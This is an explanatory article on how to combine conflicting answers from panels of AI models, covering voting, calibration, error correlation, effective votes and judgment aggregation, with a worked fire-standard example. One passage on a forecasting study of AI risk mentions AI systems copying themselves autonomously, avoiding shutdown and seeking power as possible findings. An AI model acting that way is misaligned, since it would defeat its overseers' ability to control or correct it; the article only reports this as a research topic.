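# Decision procedures for AI systems that disagree

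## What a procedure for conflicting AI answers has to do

A decision procedure for conflicting AI answers is a set of rules for turning several AI systems' answers to one question into a result that a person or institution can act on. The result may be a single answer, a probability, or an instruction to find out more. The systems that receive the question form a *panel*, and each is a *member*. Most of the panels that researchers have measured consist of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and reply to questions in ordinary language. Courts with several judges, medical boards and groups of forecasters faced the same problem long before AI, and much of the theory comes from them.

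The obvious procedure is to count votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well that works, using 15 language models without web access and 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. Each question had four options, one of them correct. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly and the weakest 57.7%. A *majority vote*, which takes the most frequent answer, scored 84.3%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

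These numbers give two standards for judging a procedure. The *best-single baseline* is the accuracy of the best member alone, here 90.5%. Taking the vote of all 15 models got 19 more questions wrong than asking only Gemini. The *oracle ceiling* is the share of questions on which at least one member is right, here 98.4%. No rule that picks among the members' answers can exceed it, because no model gave the correct option on the other five questions. Even a perfect picking rule would have added only 24 correct answers to Gemini's score.

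Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The make-up of the panel must also have mattered, because eight of the 15 models scored below 73% and each of their votes counted as much as Gemini's.

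Although the vote scored below Gemini, it beat the average model, which scored about 75%, and would have ranked fifth among the individual models. Voting would therefore have helped only someone who didn't know which model was strongest, since using that model alone would have given better results.

### How much the rule can change

Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised rule, meaning one that works without questions whose answers are known, recovers what the panel collectively gets right. The only rule they report is the plain vote, which isn't enough to support a claim about all unsupervised rules. Their conclusion also leaves open what a rule could do if it learned from known answers.

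*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) tested a vote among seven older models on 555 four-option questions. The best model scored 95.3%, the vote 88.6%, and the oracle ceiling was 99.8%. Weighting each model's vote by its record on other questions raised the vote's score to 96.2%, a gain of 7.6 points (95% interval 5.1 to 10.7). Both votes used the same answers, so the gain came entirely from the change of rule. The weighted vote beat the best single model by only 0.9 points, and the paper gives no interval for that difference, so it is safer to treat the two as tied.

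The oracle ceiling rises with every member added, including useless ones. Fifteen systems guessing at random and independently on four-option questions would produce at least one right answer on about 98.7% of them, slightly more than the 15 real models managed. A high ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the right answers come from more than guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with repeated answers from one model. On a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, a model without the paper's extra training got every problem right at least once when given about 8,000 tries at each.

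Luck can inflate the gap between ceiling and baseline too. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five models from one base model, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a model solved it in at least two of the 16 attempts. Choosing the best model separately for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more than the best single model did. The researchers then shuffled the recorded successes and failures among the five models within each problem, which removes any real difference in what the models are good at. The gap was still 9.6 points on average. Models from different companies presumably differ more than these five do, so the proportion will not carry over, but luck can still inflate the gap between them.

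Researchers usually identify the best single model by scoring every model on the same questions they then use for the comparison, but an institution has to choose beforehand. A panel should therefore generally be compared with the member that did best on earlier questions. In the Colombian test, though, Gemini's lead over every other model was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be luck. The same caution applies to panels chosen after the fact. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark on which the best model scored 90.0% and only one of 359 questions was missed by every model, warns that its best combinations were picked and scored on the same questions.

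### Aggregation and adjudication

*Aggregation* combines the members' answers by a fixed rule, such as a vote or an average. In *adjudication*, a human or AI judge examines the conflicting answers and decides between them. Aggregation takes little computation and always gives the same result for the same answers, but it does not account for the quality of the arguments behind them. A judge can overrule the majority, whether the majority is right or wrong.

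Eye screening for people with diabetes offers an example of each. Graders look at photographs of the retina and decide whether the damage is bad enough to refer the patient to a specialist. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists graded the same eyes for severity and often disagreed. When the researchers reduced the scale to two grades, refer or don't refer, they dropped adjudication, because three graders with two options always produce a majority. The three agreed on 588 eyes and split two to one on 81. A majority is not necessarily reliable, though. Counted by patient, there were 26 splits, and an automated grading system matched the majority in 12 of them and the dissenter in 14.

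*Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* describes the other route, in which graders from other screening programmes re-examined the images when human graders and an automated system disagreed about a referral. The researchers mixed in a similar number of images on which the two had agreed, so that the new graders could not tell which cases were in dispute.

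### The choices every procedure makes

Whichever route it takes, a procedure has to fix the question, the panel, the rule, what counts as settled, and what happens otherwise.

A procedure has to check the wording and form of the question before it counts answers. The models that did well on Colombian multiple-choice questions did far worse when they had to write the answer, and none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Some disagreements come from faults in the question, which no voting rule can fix. Two of the ten hardest multiple-choice items concerned a government resolution that the models had not received, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

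Choosing the panel means deciding which systems to ask and how many. Adding a member helps only if it is sometimes right where the others are wrong, and a much weaker member has fewer chances to help. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) gives a limit on the gain for two members. If both are right 80% of the time, a perfect rule for picking between their answers could add at most 20 percentage points to either one's accuracy. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the average is the same, but picking can add at most 10 points to the better one's accuracy. At a fixed average, each point of difference between the two lowers the maximum gain by half a point.

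The rule turns the answers into a result. It may be a plain vote, a weighted vote, an average of probabilities or a judge's ruling.

A procedure has to define when a question counts as settled, since even a plain vote can end in a tie. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) analyses a stricter rule than a plain vote, under which an answer wins only if it collects a set number of votes and beats its rival. Otherwise the outcome is "no consensus". In the test by Nee and colleagues, the plain vote produced a winner on 97.3% of questions and was right on 91.1% of those. Counting every tie as a mistake lowers its accuracy to 88.6%.

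Many procedures treat a case as settled when the members agree. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of a national eye-screening programme, built its answer key this way. If the algorithm and the human grader gave an image the same grade and no specialist had reviewed the image, that grade stood. This saves a great deal of work, but it lets through every *shared error*, a wrong answer on which all or most members agree, because comparing answers cannot reveal it.

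Finally, the procedure needs a rule for *escalation*, which means passing unresolved cases to a person, a test or a procedure that uses more resources instead of answering them. How sure one should be before answering without escalation depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Calibration, the Brier score and error correlation

A member can give a probability as well as a verdict, and it then matters how well the probability matches how often the outcome occurs. This match is called *calibration*. Suppose a system gives each of 20 products a 70% chance of passing a safety test. If 14 pass, the system is well calibrated at that level. If only ten pass, the actual pass rate is 50%, and anyone who relied on the 70% figure took more risk than they thought.

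Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful answer. If half of all products pass, a system that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user distinguish products that will pass from those that will fail. The *Brier score* also reflects how well a system makes that distinction. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the product passes and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. The system that always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Another system might sort the products into two groups, give one group 90% and the other 10%, and be right about both frequencies. It would be just as well calibrated, but its Brier score would average 0.09.

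Those two measures apply to one system at a time. *Error correlation* measures how far members tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). Suppose two systems each get 20 questions wrong out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be wrong on about four questions, a fifth of a fifth. If they are both wrong on 12, the correlation is 0.5. If they are wrong on the same 20, it is 1, and on yes-or-no questions the second system gives the same answers as the first. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formal version of this point, in which voting among perfectly correlated models brings no gain however many there are. Real panels fall in between; Nee and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.285 between pairs of their seven models.

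### What users are already offered

The AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council, a consumer feature that compares answers from AI models, on 5 February 2026 for web users on its Max subscription, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. According to the technology news site CIOL, three models, for example Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, answer the same query at once. A separate model then reads the three responses, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that marks where the models agreed and disagreed.

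Microsoft followed on 30 March 2026 with two features for Researcher, the research tool in its Copilot assistant, announced on the company's blog in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). With Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and a judge model summarises where the two agree and diverge. Microsoft's help page adds that users keep both reports and can choose one or combine them. With Critique, one model writes a draft and a second reviews and improves it. The announcement gives benchmark results for Critique but not for Council, including a gain of 2.58 points in factual accuracy over Researcher with a single model. Microsoft measured these results itself, with an OpenAI model as the grader.

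These products choose the panel of models and summarize the answers, but they leave the user to decide most of what is settled. Showing where the models disagree is useful, but their agreement is a less reliable guide. CIOL describes users moving faster when the models agree, which is reasonable only to the extent that the models make their errors independently, and the Colombian models mostly did not.

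### A case to work through

Each later step uses the following example, whose figures are invented. An agency has to decide whether a product meets a fire standard. It asks five AI systems, and they disagree.

| System | Verdict | Past accuracy | Stated probability that the product meets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | meets | 60% | 0.70 |
| B | meets | 60% | 0.70 |
| C | meets | 60% | 0.65 |
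| D | does not meet | 80% | 0.15 |
| E | does not meet | 75% | 0.20 |

Approving a product that fails the standard costs the agency 100, and rejecting one that meets it costs 20. A laboratory test costs 5 and shows conclusively whether the product meets the standard.

A simple count favours approval by three to two, but the two systems that answer no have the best records. The best-single baseline is D's 80%. The oracle ceiling doesn't help here because the panel has given both possible answers, so at least one system must be right.

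The last two columns also do not quite match. A assigns 70% confidence to a kind of verdict it gets right 60% of the time. D's 0.15 amounts to 85% confidence that the product fails, against a record of 80%. All five systems are five to ten points more confident than their records would suggest. One product is not enough to show that they are badly calibrated, since a system may have good reason to be more confident in one case than in another. The table also does not show how often A, B and C make the same mistakes, so the agency cannot know whether it has three independent opinions in favour of approval or something closer to one.

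## Working out what the systems disagree about

The agency's five systems may have split three to two because they read the question differently, relied on different test reports or weighed the risks differently, or because some of them are simply wrong. Voting is designed for the last case. In the others, it usually makes more sense to fix the cause and ask again. The agency should therefore find out what the systems disagree about before it counts votes, starting with the easiest checks.

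### Matching answers that mean the same thing

Answers can differ in wording and agree in substance. If one system writes "passes" and another "meets the standard", a program that compares the text letter by letter will wrongly report a conflict. *CoE* (2026), which presents a measure of uncertainty for groups of language models, puts two answers together if each entails the other. This test puts "passes" with "meets the standard" but not with "passes if installed on brick", because a product that passes on brick may not pass on other surfaces. That difference matters to a fire regulator.

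Wording can have a large effect on measured results. Rakshit and Flanigan (2025), in *Multi-LLM Verification for Question Answering under Conflicting Contexts*, put 813 factual questions to GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 and scored the short answers in two ways. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the three, scored 56.3% when an answer had to match the reference exactly and 70.8% on F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Some of the gap comes from answers that were only partly right, and some presumably comes from correct answers that were worded differently.

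Two-way entailment works less well when answers overlap. The three models answered "Portugal and Spain", "Spain" and "The Dominican Republic" when asked where the last name Tavarez comes from. "Portugal and Spain" does not follow from "Spain", so the test puts all three answers in separate groups, even though the first two overlap. Splitting compound answers into single claims before matching them avoids this. Numerical answers need an agreed tolerance. For example, fire resistance times of 59 and 61 minutes may count as the same answer, unless the limit is 60.

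### Asking each system again

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a system can answer the same question differently on another try. One answer from each system is therefore not enough to tell whether two systems disagree or whether each one's answers vary between tries. The agency should ask each system the same question several times, and then several times in different words, since small changes in wording can also change the answer.

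Suppose one system answers "meets" in nine tries out of ten, and another answers "does not meet" in eight out of ten. Two answers drawn at random from the first system will differ 18% of the time (1 − 0.9² − 0.1²). One answer drawn from each system will differ 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The extra 56 percentage points come from the difference between the systems. Now suppose that both systems answer "meets" five times out of ten. Two answers then differ half the time, whether they come from the same system or from different ones. A single try of each system could easily produce a conflict, but only because both are unsure, not because they differ from each other.

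Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use the same subtraction in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, but they measure how similar two answers are instead of classing them as "same" or "different", because their answers are longer texts. They tested the method with five small open models on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and mathematics. They compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from a single model, so that the number of answers was equal.

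Asking one model the same question repeatedly did not reveal its confident mistakes, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks certain. Comparing its answers with those of other models caught some of these mistakes. Among the 5% of answers on which a model varied least, Hamidieh and colleagues found significantly more disagreement with the other models on wrong answers than on correct ones. This difference shrank as the model's own variation rose. Comparing models was most informative on tasks with one correct answer, like the agency's. The method weights every model equally, which assumes that the models are about equally good, and A to E are not.

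However, a model can be consistent without being accurate. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) reports three runs of the model Gemma 4 on a task about political advertising. The model scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its results varied little between runs, but it still made many mistakes.

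Disagreement between systems reveals only some of the gaps in their knowledge. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the uncertainty that comes from these gaps into a visible part, the spread among the models' predictions, and an invisible part, which comparing predictions cannot detect. The spread shrinks slowly as models grow. With the reported exponents of about 0.08 to 0.20, making the models ten times larger would reduce it by 17% to 37%. The invisible part shrinks faster, but a panel's answers don't show how much is left.

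Researchers often call variation within one model's answers *aleatoric* uncertainty and variation between models *epistemic* uncertainty, but they do not use these labels consistently. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) replaces the two-way split with three sources: an ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in how the model generates text. A panel's records should state whether variation came from repeating the question, rephrasing it or changing the system, because that description stays clear whichever labels researchers use.

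### Checking the question, the evidence, the values and the reasoning

If each system keeps to its answer and the systems still conflict, four causes remain.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | A more specific question removes the conflict | Choose one reading and ask again |
| Different evidence | The systems cite different documents, and agree once they have the same ones | Give every system the same documents |
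| Different values | The systems agree on the facts but recommend different actions | Ask only for facts and probabilities; the institution supplies the values |
| Plain error | An answer contradicts its own source, its own calculation or a known fact | Correct the faulty step and work out the answer again |

To check whether its question is ambiguous, the agency can write more specific versions, such as one for each edition of the fire standard, and see whether the answers differ between them. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a measurement by dividing the expected error of a prediction into a part that a clearer question would remove, a part that a better model would remove, and a part that neither would remove.

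The part of a system's uncertainty due to the question is the average amount by which uncertainty falls once the system knows which version was meant. Suppose a system is certain that the product meets the old edition and certain that it fails the new one, and the agency is equally likely to have meant either. Before clarification, the system gives the product a 50% chance of passing, which is one bit of uncertainty. Clarification removes all of it, so the whole bit came from the question. If the system had given a 50% chance of passing under each edition, clarification would have removed none of the uncertainty.

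Vashurin and colleagues tested how well a clarification measure and disagreement between models each pick out unclear questions. They report the chance that an unclear question gets a higher score than a clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One test used 1,000 pairs, each an intact question and a damaged version of it, and the other used 1,971 questions, of which 1,141 were ambiguous. With a mixed set of models, the clarification measure scored 0.79 on the damaged questions and 0.60 on the ambiguous ones. Disagreement, measured without any clarification, scored 0.71 and 0.45. Disagreement between models is thus a poor sign of ordinary ambiguity, and the clarification measure is better but still misses a lot. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes an alternative that infers the source of the uncertainty from the spread of repeated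 answers, without rewriting the question.

A question can also have several valid answers, which may or may not conflict. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) study such questions in *Consensus or Conflict?* If the agency asks for a standard that applies to the product, two systems can name different ones and both be right, so it should ask for all the standards that apply.

The experiment by Rakshit and Flanigan gives some idea of how much each remedy helps when systems differ in their evidence. They gave all three models the same Google search results, which contradicted one another on about a quarter of the questions. GPT-4o matched the reference answer on 31.9% of questions without search results, 43.8% with them, and 53.9% when it was also asked to explain its answer.

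They then had one model read the three answers with their explanations and choose the best. With Claude 4 as the verifier, the score was 59.3%, three points above DeepSeek-R1 alone. On the 207 questions with contradictory search results, the score rose from 44.4% to 48.8%, or nine more correct answers. A second round of verification added 0.4 points overall. DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from checking three candidate answers of its own.

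Even the three-point gain may overstate the benefit. Rakshit and Flanigan instructed the verifier to prefer concise answers, which helps with exact matching, and the F1 score rose by only 1.3 points. The verifier could also write a better answer of its own, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from choosing well. They also conclude that verification beats majority voting, but their majority scores are identical to DeepSeek-R1's on all six measures in every round. The voting rule may have returned DeepSeek-R1's answer each time, which would make this a weak test of voting.

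Sharing the evidence doesn't help when the question is ambiguous. In the Tavarez example, all three models had the same search results. Several results placed the name mainly in the Dominican Republic, while another traced it to Castile in Spain. "Where does it come from?" can mean where the name began or where people have it today, and verifying the results can't determine which the user meant.

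Systems with different values can recommend different actions even when they agree on the probabilities. Suppose two systems both estimate a 70% chance that the product meets the standard. One treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad and recommends approval. The other uses the agency's figures, which assign a loss of 100 to approving a product that fails the standard and 20 to rejecting one that meets it. The expected loss is then 30 for approval (30% of 100) and 14 for rejection (70% of 20), so this system recommends rejection. Asking a third system would not settle the disagreement. The agency has already decided how bad each mistake is, so it should ask the systems for the probability and apply its own figures.

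The remaining disagreements usually come from an error of fact or reasoning. The quickest way to find the error is to ask each system for its sources and steps and look for the first step where they differ. The cause is harder to find when nearly all the systems fail on the same kind of case. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used texts about threats to compare five configurations of language models with a smaller model trained for the task. Of these texts, 120 belonged in a category called "unclear". The best language model misclassified 52% of the 120, and the smaller model 82%. The smaller model correctly classified only one of the 44 texts that all five language models got wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that one cannot tell from agreement alone whether the category is poorly defined or the models share a blind spot, and they recommend that people review such texts.

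### Finding the crux

When two systems give many reasons for opposite answers, it helps to look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change their views more than any other. In the agency's case, A puts the chance that the product meets the standard at 70% and D puts it at 15%. Suppose both say that their estimates depend heavily on whether the manufacturer's fire test applies to the finished product.

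| System | Chance that the test applies | Chance of meeting the standard if it applies | Chance if it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| D | 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% |

The two are now 55 percentage points apart. Finding out whether the test applies would narrow the gap to 15 points, whatever the answer. That question is therefore a very good crux, and a phone call may be enough to settle it.

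Human experts have tried the same thing on a much harder question, the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 in which 22 people who disagreed about this worked together. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The other eleven were domain experts who were concerned about the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants proposed questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, and the institute ranked them by how much the answer was expected to change each group's forecast.

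The two groups' views hardly converged. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments in the project. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves autonomously and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected that resolving one of its top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

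Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for their disagreement. The groups also had largely different cruxes. The concerned group's cruxes were mostly about research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The same discovery could therefore matter much more to one group than to the other.

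The project was more successful at locating the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute seems to have been about timing. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

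The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so its result may be worse than usual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These self-reports suggest that such projects change some minds but settle few disputes. For a panel of AI systems, looking for cruxes is mainly a way to choose what to check next.

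### When the answers have linked parts

When one answer depends on others, a panel can contradict itself even though every member is consistent. Suppose a product passes only if its test was valid and the result was under the limit. Three systems, X, Y and Z, each judge both conditions, and each draws the conclusion that follows from its own judgments.

| System | The test was valid | The result was under the limit | The product passes |
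|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | yes | yes |
| Y | yes | no | no |
| Z | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Majorities can accept both premises of an argument and reject the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the *discursive dilemma*, and legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem applies when a group judges at least two independent propositions, a compound such as "both are true", and the negations of all of these. One would like a rule for combining the members' judgments to meet four conditions:

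- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of members' judgments, as long as each member is complete and logically consistent.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- *Collective rationality*: the group accepts either each proposition or its negation, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

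List and Pettit show that no rule meets all four.

The three systems above illustrate the proof. Two of them accept "the test was valid", two accept "the result was under the limit", and two accept "the product does not pass". Since each proposition has two supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the rule to treat all three alike. If it accepts them all, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the group must accept their negations, which are also inconsistent: the test was not valid, the result was not under the limit, and the product passes.

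Every workable procedure therefore violates at least one condition. Voting on the two premises and deducing the conclusion from the results violates systematicity. Voting only on the conclusion violates completeness, because it leaves the group without a view on the premises. Following one trusted system violates anonymity.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, relaxes universal domain. Majority voting stays consistent if one can line up the members so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. X, Y and Z can't be lined up this way, whichever of them is in the middle. A panel can check for such an ordering after the answers come in, but one may not exist.

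Voting on the premises leads to approval more often than voting on the conclusion, so the choice between them depends on whether wrong approvals or wrong rejections matter more. Suppose each of three systems judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. If the product meets both conditions, voting on the premises approves it 80% of the time and voting on the conclusion 70%. If it fails exactly one condition, voting on the premises wrongly approves it 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the conclusion.

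Given the agency's costs, and assuming no product fails more than one condition, voting on premises is cheaper if more than about 56% of products meet both conditions. If fewer do, voting on the conclusion is cheaper. Voting on premises also has the advantage, for a public body, of producing reasons along with the verdict.

A third option is to settle the propositions in a fixed order and let earlier results constrain later ones. If the agency starts with the two premises, the product passes. If it starts with the conclusion and then decides whether the test was valid, it finds that the product fails and the test was valid, so it must conclude that the result was over the limit, although two of the three systems said the opposite. If it decides on the result before the test's validity, it must conclude that the test was invalid. The order therefore determines both the verdict and the reason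 given to the manufacturer. The agency should choose the order before it sees any answers, and it makes sense to start with the proposition that is easiest to verify.

Checking the premises is often better than voting on them. Y and Z both reject the product, but Y disputes the result and Z disputes the test. The agency can look up the result in the laboratory's report and ask an engineer about the test.

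### Merging long reports claim by claim

The problem is worse in long reports, where a single recommendation may rest on dozens of claims. It can arise from combining just two reports, which Microsoft already invites users of its Council feature to do. Suppose one report finds that the test was valid but the result was over the limit, and the other finds that the result was under the limit but the test was invalid. Both recommend rejection, but an editor who keeps the favorable finding from each will have a report that supports approval.

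A merged report that follows the majority on each claim can recommend something that none of the systems recommended, even when the panel is large and the majorities are wide. For example, if five systems check a product against five necessary conditions and each system finds a different condition unmet, each condition passes by four votes to one. The merged report would then recommend the product, although all five systems rejected it.

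Merging should therefore follow the structure of the argument. The editor, human or AI, first breaks each report into single claims, matches the equivalent ones and notes which claims support which conclusions. If a claim appears in only one report, the other systems may never have considered it, so the editor should ask them before treating it as disputed. The editor then runs the checks described above on the real conflicts, starting with the claims that most of the others depend on. Once these are settled, the editor works out each conclusion again from the surviving claims instead of copying it from one of the reports.

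The last step is to compare the new conclusion with the original ones. If all five systems recommended rejection and the merged report recommends approval, the merged report may be right, because each system may have made a different mistake. But none of the systems argued for that combination of claims, so someone should check that the claims are true together before the agency grants approval.

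## Choosing the panel and measuring its independence

Once the agency has cleared up misreadings and missing documents, a three-to-two split is a real difference of judgment. How much the agency learns from counting the votes depends on how often each system is right and how often the systems are wrong together. The agency can measure both before it asks the systems about the product.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

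The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers. If every member of a group is right more than half the time and the members vote independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows.

Suppose five members are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. All five are right on 16.8% of questions (0.7⁵), exactly four on 36.0% and exactly three on 30.9%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With nine such members, the majority is right 90.1% of the time.

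The effect reverses when members do worse than chance. If five members are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 31.7% of the time. This can happen on a misleading type of question even if every member has a good record overall.

The simple version of the theorem also assumes that every member is equally accurate, but the agency's systems aren't. Given the past accuracies of A to E, the majority would be right 79.9% of the time even if all the systems' errors were independent, so the agency would do just as well to use D alone.

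Independence is the hardest condition to meet. It means one member's mistake on a question doesn't make another member more likely to get it wrong. Some questions are harder than others for every member, which is enough to break the condition. Language models also learn from much of the same text, which can lead them to the same mistakes.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent members that would carry as much information as the actual panel. To derive it, score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose each of the k members' scores has variance v, and any two members' scores have correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of k variances, each equal to v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

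v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent members, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The panel's effective number of independent votes, n, falls from k when the correlation r is 0 to one when r is 1. If r is above 0 and stays the same as k grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Members | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
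|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

The seven models in the test by Nee and colleagues, with their average correlation of 0.285, were worth 2.6 votes.

Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources of numerical estimates is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this smaller number tends to be "remarkably low". A later note, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), calls their result surprising in its full title.

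The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces error, not how accurate the panel is. A panel of excellent members with two effective votes can be more accurate than a panel of poor members with five. The formula also treats members as interchangeable, so it can't show which of them to keep.

### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Several were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026. The two OpenAI models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced its flagship several times.

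The main test had 1,000 questions, each asking whether a hypothesis followed from a premise, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli took their most common answer as the correct one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B, a gain of two correct answers in 1,000.

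Agreement among the models was evidence that an answer was right, but it was far from conclusive. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right, compared with 63.1% of the panel's answers on the other questions. If the models had made their errors independently, almost none of the unanimous answers would have been wrong, but 29 were.

Part of the correlation comes from the choice of questions. Kohli chose equal numbers of questions with low, moderate and high human disagreement, so a model marked wrong had often sided with a minority of people. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also estimated that differences in difficulty explained 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the panel's accuracy and the 94% expected from independent voters. That estimate is less convincing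 because it measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question that is easy for people can be hard for language models.

The result held up when Kohli tried a second set of premises and hypotheses (SNLI) and two tasks that involve choosing the explanation that better fits a story (AlphaNLI) and the better of two chatbot replies (RewardBench), respectively.

| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best member |
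|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, because its members were better at that task. The best member was Qwen3-32B in the main test but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench, so an institution that picked its best model on one task could have picked the wrong one for another.

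Changing the wording of the question, the order of the options, or the randomness of the answers barely affected the number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number of votes to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 0.161, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were together worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

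### Wrong on the same questions and wrong in the same way

Error correlation measures only whether two models fail on the same questions. A vote's outcome also depends on whether they give the same wrong answer. If three of five members are wrong but each gives a different wrong answer, the correct answer still wins with two votes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Chance is an easy baseline to exceed, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Manrique and colleagues found a higher figure, 87%, in the Colombian law test.

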